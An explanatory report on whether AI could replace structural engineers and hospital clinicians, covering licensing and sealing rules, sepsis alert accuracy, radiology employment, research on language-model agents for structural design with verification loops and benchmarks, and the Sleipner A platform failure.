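# Whether AI could replace professionals in engineering and medicine, and the oversight it would need

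## What structural engineers and hospital clinicians do, and what replacing them would mean

Structural engineers work out whether a building will stand up. Hospital clinicians, meaning here the nurses and physicians on a ward, treat patients and watch for signs that they are getting worse. A mistake in either job can kill someone who could not check the work, which is the main reason governments license both professions.

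AI systems now carry out parts of both jobs. Some are statistical models that score a patient's risk or search an X-ray for one disease. Others are language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which are trained on text and can answer questions and write text or code. A language model set up to carry out a task in steps, using software tools, is called an agent. Whether any of these could replace an engineer or a clinician depends a good deal on the part of the job, so it helps to follow one building and one patient from start to finish.

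### One building, from loads to seal

An engineer designing a five-storey steel office block begins with the loads: the weight of the structure, people and furniture, wind, snow, and earthquakes in regions that have them. The design code, the published rules that the structure must satisfy, sets minimum values for most of these loads.

The engineer then chooses how the forces will reach the ground. Floors rest on beams, beams on columns, and columns on foundations. Wind pushes sideways, so the frame also needs diagonal bracing or stiff walls. This step takes a lot of judgement. For example, the architect may want no bracing in the lobby, and the soil may be soft under one corner. A poor layout makes every later step harder.

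Then the engineer builds a computer model for finite element analysis, which divides the structure into many small connected pieces to compute its forces and movements. The software combines the stiffness of all the pieces into one large set of equations, K u = f, where K is the stiffness, u the unknown movements and f the loads. It solves for u, then uses the movements to calculate the force in each piece. The software analyses the structure as entered, even if the model includes a support that will not exist on site.

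Once the engineer knows the forces, they check each member against the code. Suppose a floor beam spans 9 metres, the beams stand 3 metres apart, and each square metre of floor carries 3.5 kilonewtons of permanent load and 2.4 kilonewtons from people and furniture. American practice multiplies the permanent load by 1.2 and the load from people and furniture by 1.6 for safety, so each metre of beam has to carry 3 × (1.2 × 3.5 + 1.6 × 2.4), or about 24.1 kilonewtons. The greatest bending moment in a simply supported beam is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span. That gives about 244 kilonewton-metres, and the chosen steel section must resist more than that. The beam must also not sag too far. A common limit for sag under people and furniture is 1/360 of the span, or 25 millimetres here. A large building needs thousands of such checks, and ordinary software did most of them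 long before language models existed.

The remaining steps are detailing (the bolts, welds and reinforcement that join the members), producing the drawings that the contractor builds from, and sealing the documents. The seal is a licensed engineer's stamp, by which the engineer takes legal responsibility for a document. In the United States, sealing is the step that state law most plainly reserves for licensed engineers. Graduates, drafters and software may do nearly all of the work that leads up to it, but the engineer who seals cannot pass the responsibility to them and must have had responsible charge, the legal standard of direct control and personal supervision.

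### One patient, from vital signs to treatment

A hospital case might involve a 70-year-old woman who had bowel surgery two days ago. Every few hours a nurse or an assistant measures her pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen. At two in the morning she is breathing 24 times a minute, her pulse is 112 and her temperature is 38.4°C. None of these readings is alarming on its own, but together they could mean sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

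Many hospitals run an early warning system that uses readings like these to score patients' risk of decline and alert staff. But a nurse also notices things that nobody entered in the record, such as that a patient who was chatty at supper is now confused. The nurse calls the physician on duty or an emergency team. The physician examines the patient, orders blood tests, prescribes antibiotics and fluids, and decides whether she needs intensive care.

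In a hospital, an unlicensed assistant or a machine may take the measurements, but American state laws generally reserve the nursing assessment for registered nurses. They generally reserve diagnosis and prescribing for physicians and, within limits that vary by state, certain other licensed staff such as nurse practitioners. Hospital care has no single moment of approval like the engineer's seal, so responsibility is spread over several people and work shifts. There is also much less time to check decisions, because a patient with sepsis may have only hours, whereas an outside engineer can spend three weeks on another firm's calculations before anyone pours concrete.

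### Three meanings of "replace"

People who argue about replacement often mean quite different arrangements.

In the mildest form, **approval of each result**, the AI does a task and a person accepts or rejects the result. For example, software proposes beam sizes and an engineer reviews them. This form also includes decision support, in which software advises a professional who makes the decision.

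Under **review by sample**, the AI operates autonomously, meaning its decisions take effect without a person approving each one first. People check some of the cases, usually afterwards. A pharmacist who audits one in twenty AI-issued prescriptions can find a pattern of errors, but will be too late for most of the patients affected.

In the strongest sense of replacement, the AI acts and **no licensed professional is answerable** for the case. If a beam fails or a patient dies, there may be a company to sue, but nobody's licence is at stake.

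Neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, nor any state licensing board allows a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine, according to The Washington Post's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*. However, one AI device already checks for a single disease without a physician being answerable for the result. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes this device, IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without any physician reading them. The FDA requires that the patient be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, that the photographs reach a set resolution, and that the software stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist if the image is poor. The manufacturer will reimburse a clinic for damages from a wrong result if the clinic followed the label.

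How much further to go is disputed. In August 2026, Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* reported two opposing positions. An opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA*, co-written by former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel, argued that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five kinds of thinking work, including diagnosis and prescribing. It predicted that autonomous AI would be ready for some workflows by 2030 and warned that keeping humans in the loop might make care worse. The chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians and so has a stake in the answer, replied that physicians "have to be in the loop". A middle position is staged autonomy, which reduces human review in steps that each depend on the results of the previous one. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals.

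### Why a good alert is mostly wrong

Any claim that an AI can monitor patients rests on a few measures of accuracy that are easy to misread. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 20 develop sepsis, and an alert performs as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the alert catches, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of people without sepsis whom it does not flag, here 882 of 980, or 90 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here only 16 of 114, or 14 percent, so staff who answer every alert will find no sepsis about six times out of seven.

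This happens because sepsis is rare, so 10 percent of the healthy patients is many more people than 80 percent of the sick ones. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same alert would produce 160 true alarms and 80 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 67 percent. Simple accuracy is misleading at the original rate of 20 cases in 1,000, since a system that never alerted anyone would be right about 980 patients.

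Developers often report AUROC instead, which is the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The ward has 20 × 980 = 19,600 possible pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient, and an AUROC of 0.85 means the septic patient has the higher score in 16,660 of them. Because AUROC does not depend on how rare sepsis is or on the score at which the hospital sets the alarm, it is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how well the alarm will work on the ward.

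The same arithmetic applies to breast cancer screening, because few of the women screened have the disease. Mousa recounts a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted software that marked suspicious areas. They then performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer than before.

### Radiology, ten years after the forecast

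Radiologists, the physicians who interpret scans, have been the standard test case for whether automating a task eliminates a job. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. That deadline has passed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton has since narrowed his claim to image analysis alone.

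The forecast was reasonable about image analysis. Mousa lists several products that beat radiologists on benchmark tests, and Eadicicco (2026) counts 1,041 radiology devices among the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices with FDA approval in *This job has become the ultimate case study*. The forecast was badly wrong about training. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 residency places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. An economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez put the growth in active radiologists at about 10 percent over ten years, and in May 2026 a recruitment site listed 7,469 open posts, 1,470 of them unfilled for more than 60 days.

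One official series, however, shows radiologist employment falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimated that 26,770 radiologists were employed in May 2025, down from 31,960 in May 2023. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* counts 37,482 radiologists enrolled in 2023 with Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The bureau's figures are lower partly because it surveys employers and leaves out partners who own their practices, but that does not obviously explain the fall. Shrinking demand for radiologists would also be hard to reconcile with the vacancies and rising pay. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an average of $571,000 for 2025, up 9 percent in a year. The bureau's mean, which also excludes partners, is $381,530 and has risen since 2023.

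Britain is also short of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortfall at 32 percent, or 2,313 full-time consultants. The college, which campaigns for more radiologists, bases this figure on the staffing it thinks safe care requires, not on vacant posts. Three-quarters of departments use AI somewhere. Among those that use it to help interpret images, workload did not change in nearly three-quarters, fell in 13 percent and rose in 15 percent. One radiologist complained of having to check the AI's readings of stroke scans, often finding them wrong, and then having to explain this in the report.

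The radiologist's job survived partly because reading scans is only some of it. British consultants spend 48 percent of their time on reporting, and Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals that found 36 percent. The rest goes on advising other doctors, teaching, procedures and meetings. This explanation applies less to radiologists who mostly read scans. One former emergency radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez of reading 150 to 200 studies in each night shift, which leaves much less time for other work.

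Demand also grew when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Each scan took less time to read, and doctors ordered more of them. Imaging per insured American rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and radiologists' case loads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025.

Most of the software products look for a single finding in a single type of image, and Mousa reports that performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Physicians also kept the job because Medicare pays for a scan only if a physician makes the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software made alone.

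Radiology is therefore good evidence that automating one task need not shrink a profession when demand is growing. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that could do most of the profession's tasks, because legislatures and insurers can change the rules on payment and insurance coverage, and newer models don't have the same limits as single-purpose software.

### How many already use AI

In early 2026, 72 percent of American physicians surveyed had taken up at least one use of AI, up from 48 percent in 2024. The figure comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), in which 1,692 physicians chose from a list of 17 uses in January and February. Another 9 percent were unsure what their practice offered, and 19 percent had none. People usually quote 81 percent, which the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as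 confidence in technology grows* (2026), describes as the share of physicians who use AI in their practices. But the report defines the 81 percent as "any awareness or use", so 72 percent is the better measure of use.

Most of that use is reading and paperwork. The most common task is summarizing research and standards of care, at 39 percent, and about three in ten physicians use AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Seventeen percent use it to help with diagnosis, the use closest to replacing a physician's judgement, up from 12 percent two years earlier.

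No sound figure exists for how many structural engineers use AI. The closest is in *A Transformative Era*, from the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA), which reports that almost 30 percent of respondents use AI weekly or daily but gives neither a date nor a sample size. Surveys of the wider building sector disagree. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reported that 27 percent of 1,000 professionals polled by a software vendor use AI in their operations. The Engineering Management Institute's *The Present & Future of Work in Engineering & Architecture* (2026) found that 88 percent use it at work and 21 percent use it daily. Arup's *Architects and engineers relying daily on AI to design cities and infrastructure*, a survey that the engineering consultancy commissioned, found that 36 percent rely on it every day, a larger share than ASCE reported for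 any use.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because people count different things as AI. NCSEA's *Structural Engineering Report Explores the Future of AI Adoption, Workforce, and Teams* describes firms that prefer AI built into the design programs they already own, and an engineer may use such a feature without thinking of it as AI. None of these surveys shows how often an AI's output ends up in a sealed design.

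## Language-model agents that analyse and design structures

A language model asked to size a steel beam will usually give a fluent answer, even if a beam of that size would sag or break. Researchers who build agents for structural engineering have mostly dealt with this by having the language model interpret the request and propose dimensions or write an input file, while ordinary engineering software does the calculations. Several agents often share the language model's work, each with its own instructions and a narrow task.

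After the calculation, some systems pass the results to the user and stop, while others send any failures back to the language model, which revises the design until the software finds no more. The software then works as an external verifier, a separate check that the AI cannot influence. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Fuzhou University in China test this second arrangement in some detail. Their system designs beams, trusses and flat frames to Chinese codes and repairs its own violations.

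### How the Fuzhou system works

Five agents handle a request in turn. The first converts the user's words into design parameters. The second runs the finite element analysis and the code check, and the third scores the design for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. The last two produce the drawings and the report. The agents decide which tools to call, but conventional code does the calculations, using the open-source program OpenSeesPy as the solver.

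Errors can enter such a system at several points, so Luo and colleagues built three layers of verification.

The first layer tests the solver. The team ran it on ten standard problems and compared its answers with textbook formulas, allowing an error of 1 percent, or with separate models in the commercial program ANSYS, allowing 2 to 3 percent. The solver passed all ten tests and must pass them again after any change to its code.

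The second layer tests the structural model the agents built. Before each analysis, the software checks that the structure has nodes (the points where members meet), at least one support and a load. It then shows the user a picture of the structure with its dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for confirmation. This lets the user catch any requests that the language model has misread, for example by taking the total length of a structure for the span of one part.

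The third layer, the code check, compares deflection, stress and, for compressed truss members, slenderness with the permitted limits. It outputs a list of violations, each with the actual value, the limit and the excess.

That list drives the repair loop, which the team writes as

V = Φ(Ψ(θ))

Here θ is the set of design parameters, such as the span, load, material and section. Ψ is the finite element analysis, and Φ is the code check, which turns the resulting movements and forces into V, the set of violations. If V is empty, the design complies. Otherwise the software puts the violations into a new prompt with an instruction on how to change the design, such as to deepen the section. The language model proposes new parameters, and the analysis and check run again, for up to ten rounds. If violations remain after the tenth, the system marks the design as failed and lists them for the engineer.

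A design that complies may still go through a second loop intended to improve its quality score. The language model proposes three variants, the software analyses each one, and the variant with the highest score is selected.

### One beam through the loop

Suppose a user asks for a simply supported steel beam that spans 6 metres and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre. The greatest deflection of such a beam is

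δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

where w and L are again the load per metre and the span, and E is the stiffness of steel, 200 gigapascals. I is the second moment of area, which measures how well the shape of the section resists bending. If the agent first proposes a section with I = 6.0 × 10⁷ mm⁴, the beam deflects 28.1 millimetres. The system's limit for this type of beam is L/250, or 24 millimetres, so the check reports an excess of 17 percent. The language model then picks a deeper section with I = 8.0 × 10⁷ mm⁴. The deflection falls to 21.1 millimetres, V is empty and the beam passes.

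An engineer could have rearranged the formula and found at once that I must be at least 7.0 × 10⁷ mm⁴. The loop is more useful for structures where changing one member shifts the forces in all the others.

Suppose the room above is for storage and the true load is 30 kilonewtons per metre. The beam will deflect 31.6 millimetres, almost a third more than the limit. But θ still contains 20, so the checker calculates 21.1 millimetres and passes the beam. More rounds of repair would not help, because the checker reports no violation to repair. The strength check has the same flaw, since it uses a bending moment of 90 kilonewton-metres when the true figure is 135. The repaired beam can take only about 14 percent more than the stated load before it exceeds the deflection limit.

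A verifier of this kind can therefore catch conflicts between the parameters it receives and the rules programmed into it. Such conflicts include many language-model errors, such as bad arithmetic and undersized members. The verifier cannot catch a false parameter, a missing rule, or a beam that the contractor builds differently. In the Fuzhou system, a user who knows the right load and checks the preview could notice the wrong one. Luo and colleagues did not test whether users would do so, as their experiments replaced the user with a script that gave default answers.

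In *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) built agents that estimate the probability that a structural member will fail, given uncertain loads and materials. A solver calculates every probability, and the user confirms the main decisions along the way. The researchers still warn that a mistake in setting up the problem can carry through to the final estimate.

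### What the 44 test cases showed

Luo and colleagues tested their system on 44 cases of five types, with ten runs of each. The table compares the full system with the same five agents when both loops are switched off.

| Structure | Cases | Complied without the loops | Complied with the loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever (fixed at one end only) | 8 | 100% | 100% |
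| Continuous beam (over several supports) | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

The simplest beams needed no repair, and the whole gain came from the continuous beams, trusses and frames. Adding agents alone did not help. A language model with a single prompt and no tools also reached 56.8 percent, as did a single agent with all the tools, so the checker's feedback produced the improvement.

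About six of the 440 runs with the loops failed, all of them on frames. The loop can enlarge a member but cannot add a column or rearrange the layout, and these frames started with poor layouts. The system reported each failure, which matters more to an engineer than a slightly higher pass rate.

The same checker steers the repairs and decides whether the design complies, so the 98.6 percent figure shows that the loop nearly always reaches its own target, not that an experienced engineer would accept that share of the designs. The team leaves a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work.

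The loops also made the structures about 5.8 percent lighter, and the average minimum safety factor fell from 10.4 to 6.7. Luo and colleagues regard this as removing waste, which is reasonable when the factors are so high. But a design closer to its limits leaves less margin for errors such as applying the wrong load to the beam.

To find out which parts mattered, the team removed them one at a time on nine of the cases. Without the repair loop, compliance fell from 100 to 71.1 percent. Without the second loop, every design still complied, but the average quality score dropped from 72.4 to 67.5 out of 100. Removing the software that looks up code clauses made little difference to the score, as did removing the rules that stop the language model from saving material at the expense of safety. The lookup software mainly lets an engineer trace a violation to its source.

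The paper also credits the repair loop with about 70 percent of the improvement in the 23 cases it classes as starting too weak. This figure is less reliable, because those 23 cases include eight simply supported beams, and all twelve beams of that type passed without any repair.

Replacing the language model DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no detectable difference, as both reached 100 percent compliance. However, the comparison used only five cases, and models that both score 100 percent on easy problems may still differ on hard ones. The team could not include a third model, Qwen-Max, because their software failed to read its output format. They accept that the test is too small to prove that the choice of model is unimportant.

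A typical design took about two minutes of computing and cost less than one US cent, but Luo and colleagues call the system "a verifiable assistant, not an autonomous designer". It handles only flat structures that return to their original shape when the load is removed, and its code library contains two Chinese standards. A qualified engineer remains responsible for the result.

### Turning a description into a model

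In the beam example, the person making the request supplied the wrong load, but agents can introduce such errors too. Three studies led by the University of Miami in 2026 measured how often they do. The agents had to analyse frames, not design them or check whether they satisfied a design code. The user gives a complete description of a frame, including its dimensions, supports, loads and sections, and the agents turn it into a model that finite element software can run.

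*A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) tests a multi-agent system on 20 flat frames with three or five bays and up to five storeys. Separate agents plan the order of assembly, list the nodes, list the members, assign the loads and write the script. Between some of these steps, ordinary code checks for faults such as duplicate nodes or members that connect to nothing, and a fault triggers another attempt. In ten runs per frame, the system was right every time on 18 frames and nine times on each of the other two.

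The agents in that system use two language models. When the team ran all the agents on one of them, Llama 3.3, average accuracy fell from 99 to 79 percent, and the errors were often elementary. In one case the storey heights were 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres, so the upper three floors should have been at 12, 14 and 15 metres, but the agent put them at 13, 16 and 18.

In April the group applied the method to the open-source program OpenSees and the commercial programs SAP2000 and ETABS. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies of 98 percent in OpenSees, 100 percent in SAP2000 and 99 percent in ETABS, with at least 90 percent on every frame in every program. The group also gave the same descriptions to two general models without the agents. In OpenSees, GPT-5.2 was correct 18 percent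 of the time and Gemini-3-Pro 79 percent, but neither was ever correct in SAP2000 or ETABS.

The zeros are weak evidence that the models cannot analyse structures. SAP2000 rejects a file if any table name is wrong, and GPT-5.2 wrote "LOAD PATTERNS" where the program requires "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS". The Miami agents had the syntax rules in their instructions, whereas the general models had to write the whole file in one go.

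GPT-5.2's results in OpenSees are more worrying because roughly a third of its scripts ran without an error message but gave the wrong forces. About half of its scripts ran, and only 18 percent of the total were correct. Every Gemini-3-Pro script that ran was correct.

The June study, *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), moved to three dimensions. Its agentic system averaged 90 percent accuracy on ten irregular frames, with setbacks, open atriums and L-shaped or U-shaped plans. The newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1 Pro scored zero on their own, again partly because SAP2000 rejected their files. Some of their structural models also had the wrong layout or missing parts. GPT-5.4 once extended an atrium across the full width of a building, and Gemini-3.1 Pro left out many beams.

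In June, the multi-agent system sometimes gave columns the properties of beams, omitted a load or added one that nobody had asked for. These errors matter for the beam example because a model with a missing load can still run, and a code checker would then compare an understated deflection with the limit. Geng and colleagues caught the errors because they had already built a correct model of each frame by hand and required the monitored results to agree within 1 percent. An office that used the agents to avoid building the model would have nothing to compare the results with. The researchers suggest that engineers inspect the geometry and loads on screen before running the analysis, so catching errors would again depend on a person's attention.

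### Tests of stronger models

Language models have improved since those comparisons. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 standard analysis tasks with three attempts at each. In one condition, the models had the solver and other tools but only general instructions. In the other, they also had detailed guidance for each type of structure and stricter checks as they worked. An attempt succeeded only if the structural model, the numerical results and every other required item were right.

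| Language model | General instructions | Full workflow |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 36.7% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of all nine | 22.0% | 82.9% |

With general instructions, the agents produced a structural model in 87 percent of attempts, but it matched the correct structure in only 25 percent, so a plausible file is poor evidence that the work is right. The two conditions differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which piece of guidance helped most. The choice of agent program seems to matter less. A general-purpose program with the same engineering tools and guidance scored 96.7 percent with GLM-5.2, though it took about twice as long.

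The agents did much worse when Qin and colleagues gave them images or computer-aided design files instead of complete written descriptions. Average success fell to 53.2 percent, and the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 76.7 percent. The agents usually recognised the type of structure but often got its supports, loads or connections between members wrong. They were also inconsistent, with only about a third of the combinations of model and task succeeding on all three attempts.

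An earlier test found a similar gap between code that runs and a model that is right. In *Rethinking Scientific Modeling*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write building models for 128 cases, with five tries at each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a script that ran in 80 percent of the cases, and in 18 percent it met the strictest standard, which combined engineering rules with a realistic period of vibration. EngDesign, a broader engineering benchmark that Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Toward Engineering AGI*, also uses simulation to judge whether a design works.

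Stronger models have appeared since July, and they may score higher than these did with general instructions. Better preparation raised the same models' scores from 22.0 to 82.9 percent, so testing a model without that preparation can understate what an engineering firm could achieve with it. Such a test can also become out of date within months.

### Who decides that a design passes

The Fuzhou study left open whether a loop could change a structure's layout and whether a language model could do the checker's job. In October, *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addressed both questions with an agent for reinforced concrete buildings, developed by a group from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Sichuan University. The language model chooses changes such as adding a wall or a stiff central core, a conventional search finds the smallest column size that works, and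 only a physics engine can accept the design.

The main comparison used 130 buildings that needed a change of layout, with three runs for each of four language models. Between 77 and 91 percent of the designs passed the physics engine's first set of checks, depending on the language model. The choice of model had a much larger effect on general coding agents. Codex, for example, passed 83 percent of the time with one language model and 14 percent with another.

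The group then tested 60 buildings with a language model as the judge instead of the physics engine. The judge accepted 49 percent of the designs, but only 21 percent complied with the rules. Of the accepted designs, 58 percent broke the rules, and a stronger judge reduced that share only to 57 percent.

Both judges had to predict how the building would behave from the brief, the code limits and the design parameters alone, without any simulator results. The experiment is strong evidence that a language model cannot replace the calculation. It doesn't test a language model that reviews a completed calculation, which would be closer to what a human checker does.

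The physics engine also had gaps. Jiang and colleagues tested each finished design with checks the agent had not used while designing: recorded earthquakes, varying wind, and a single detailing rule that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. Of all the answers from their system, 58 to 62 percent passed the earthquake check and 67 to 71 percent the wind check, but only 35 to 46 percent met the detailing rule. Between 24 and 36 percent passed every check.

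In a test with one language model, adding the missing rule to the loop lowered the share of designs that passed the first checks from 91 to 62 percent, because many had relied on beams that were too deep for their spans. But it raised the share that passed everything from 36 to 45 percent. A missing rule is thus easy to fix once somebody notices it, though this test covered only one of the many detailing rules in real design codes.

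The language model contributed less than one might expect on easier buildings. The group compared their agent with an ordinary search program on 59 buildings that needed no change of layout, and both found compliant designs for the same 58. The agent needed fewer simulations and its designs did much better in the later wind check, but they used 5.7 percent more concrete. When the group sorted 3,216 buildings by difficulty, no system could solve 1,035 of them.

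Even the additional earthquake and wind checks were not fully independent, since they used the same physical model of the building as the loop, so an error in that model would affect both. In engineering, an independent check is a review by engineers who did not produce the design, ideally using their own model.

### From test problems to a real building

Real projects are more complicated than any of these tests, starting with the shape of the structure. The Fuzhou structures are two-dimensional, and the Miami system can represent a building only if its floor plan divides into rectangles. The Miami system cannot yet represent curved façades or sloping columns. It also leaves out bracing and shear walls, which are stiff walls that can do the same job as bracing.

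Research on these agents mostly leaves out foundations. Every frame in the Miami benchmarks stands on fixed supports, which cannot sink or rotate as supports on real soil do. If one corner of a building settles more than the others, the frame is subjected to forces that the model doesn't include. Some researchers have built agents for foundation design, but Jeon and colleagues point to one such system in which the language model produced the numbers itself without running any code.

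Connections also get little attention. A frame model represents a joint as a node, so someone still has to detail the joint so that workers on site can reach and assemble it.

The tests also involve analysing a finished structure under its final loads. A half-built frame may lack the floors and bracing that will later steady it, and fresh concrete adds weight before it has hardened enough to carry load. In an existing building, the engineer first has to find out what is there, because the original drawings may be lost and the reinforcement is hidden inside the concrete. Even a very capable language model cannot get that information from a prompt that does not contain it.

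Conflicting information is the only complication that the tests cover, and they cover it in a simple form. Qin and colleagues gave their agents 50 tasks with missing, invalid or contradictory information, or with requests that the system could not support. The agents asked for clarification in about 96 percent of the cases that called for it, and 82.6 percent of attempts succeeded overall. These results are encouraging, but the conflicts were part of a short exchange. On a real project, the architect's drawing might show an opening where the engineer's drawing shows a beam, in two files issued weeks apart, and nobody will have told the agent to compare them.

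The strongest claim about practical use concerns MASSE, a system whose agents take the roles of analyst, engineer and manager in a consulting firm. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Automating Structural Engineering Workflows with Large Language Model Agents* that it cuts an expert's work from about two hours to minutes, and they conclude that most real-world structural engineering workflows "can be fully automated". Luo and colleagues report that the system completed a real design for a steel storage rack. Racks are a favourable case because they repeat a small range of parts and usually stand on an existing floor. The result is therefore better evidence for automating routine, repetitive designs than for automating most of the profession's work.

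Chinese researchers have worked for longer on the layout of shear walls in apartment buildings, using neural networks that are not language models. The first, StructGAN, appeared in 2021 and converts an architect's floor plan into a structural drawing showing the walls. Later versions include an estimate of mechanical performance in the training. Luo and colleagues say the networks' layouts have become more sensible, but that the networks work only on buildings like those in their training data and cannot guarantee compliance with each clause of the code. They describe methods and drawings but do not report on the construction of any layout, so their paper does not show whether engineers checked one before it was built.

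It is clearer who checked the language-model systems' work. The Fuzhou designs had to satisfy the system's own code checker. The Miami models had to match reference solutions, and the researchers built the ones for three-dimensional frames by hand. Jiang and colleagues state that no licensed engineer reviewed any of their designs, and that a pass means a design complies with the clauses they tested, not that the building is safe.

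## Two structures that failed after computer analysis and review

Nobody noticed in time that the computer analysis was wrong for Sleipner A, a concrete oil platform that sank in a Norwegian fjord in 1991, or for a footbridge that collapsed onto a Miami road in 2018. Neither case involved AI. In both, experienced engineers used established software and other people reviewed the work, but the builders still relied on a wrong number. If AI produces designs faster, the same sort of reviewer will have many more numbers to check.

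### The platform that sank before it reached the sea

The base of Sleipner A was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells, 110 metres high. Four of the cells extended upwards as shafts to support the deck. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular voids called tricells. The tricells were open at the top, so seawater filled them once the cells were submerged, and the tricell walls had to withstand its pressure.

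That pressure was greatest before the platform went into service. To fit the deck, the builders sink the base about 20 metres deeper than it will later stand, float the deck over it, and pump out water until the base rises and lifts the deck. On 23 August 1991 the base was about 5 metres short of the planned depth when a tricell wall broke. Water entered a drill shaft faster than the pumps could remove it, and the cells imploded as the base sank. Nobody died, according to Industriminne Equinor, a history of the company that operated the platform. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

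An engineer who is unsure about a wall on land can make it thicker, but an offshore platform with walls that are too thick will not float, or will be unstable under tow. Designers of these platforms therefore used rather low safety factors. They specified the outer walls of Sleipner A at 490 millimetres instead of 500, which suggests how much they trusted their calculations.

### How a coarse mesh hides shear

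The wall broke under shear, a force that pushes one part of a wall past the part next to it. When water pushes on a wall, the shear is greatest at the two ends. According to SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation, the designers' finite element analysis understated the shear stresses in the tricell by 47 percent.

A simplified strip of wall shows how this can happen. If the strip spans a distance L and water pushes on it with an even pressure p, each end carries half the load, so the shear there is pL/2. The shear falls steadily to zero in the middle. Suppose the software divides the strip into four elements and gives the shear at the centre of each. The centre of the end element is L/8 from the support, where the shear is 3pL/8, so the largest value in the output is 25 percent too low. With two elements the error is 50 percent, and with sixteen it is about 6 percent.

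The real analysis was more complicated because it modelled the whole base and derived the forces in each wall from the stresses in the elements. Ivar (1997), in a paper for SINTEF, called for more robust ways to derive those forces and for commercial software that warns users when an error is likely. The tricell has since become a training problem in *NBC Number 06* (2016), from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, in which engineers start with a basic mesh and refine it.

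An engineer can check the force on the wall by hand, without a mesh. The pressure under 65 metres of seawater is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. If the wall spans 4 metres, each end must carry 650 × 4 / 2, or 1,300 kilonewtons, for every metre of its height. A computer result of 690 would give the engineer reason to doubt the analysis.

### The wall that nobody looked at

The designers also overestimated how much shear the wall could take. They used the method in the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which overstated how much compression along the wall strengthens it against shear. By that method the wall would fail at a head of 120 metres, above the 105 metres required with a safety factor of 1.5. It failed at about 65. If the 120-metre figure assumes the correct shear force, the wall would have passed the design check even with a perfect mesh, so a better mesh would not have saved the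 platform.

The two errors together affected the reinforcement. Stirrups are steel ties that run through the thickness of a wall and hold it together against shear. In the tricell walls, they stopped just below where the wall broke. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall would have resisted about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued upwards, or if a steel bar crossing the corner of the tricell had been half a metre longer. Either change would probably have let the platform survive the fitting of its deck, but without the intended safety margin.

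Collins and colleagues describe the project's quality assurance as expensive and very formal. The software tested several thousand places on the structure under several hundred load combinations and picked out the critical ones, which engineers could then check by hand. It did not pick out the ends of the tricell walls because it had underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength there. An AI repair loop that used the same mesh and the same code formula would have passed the wall too.

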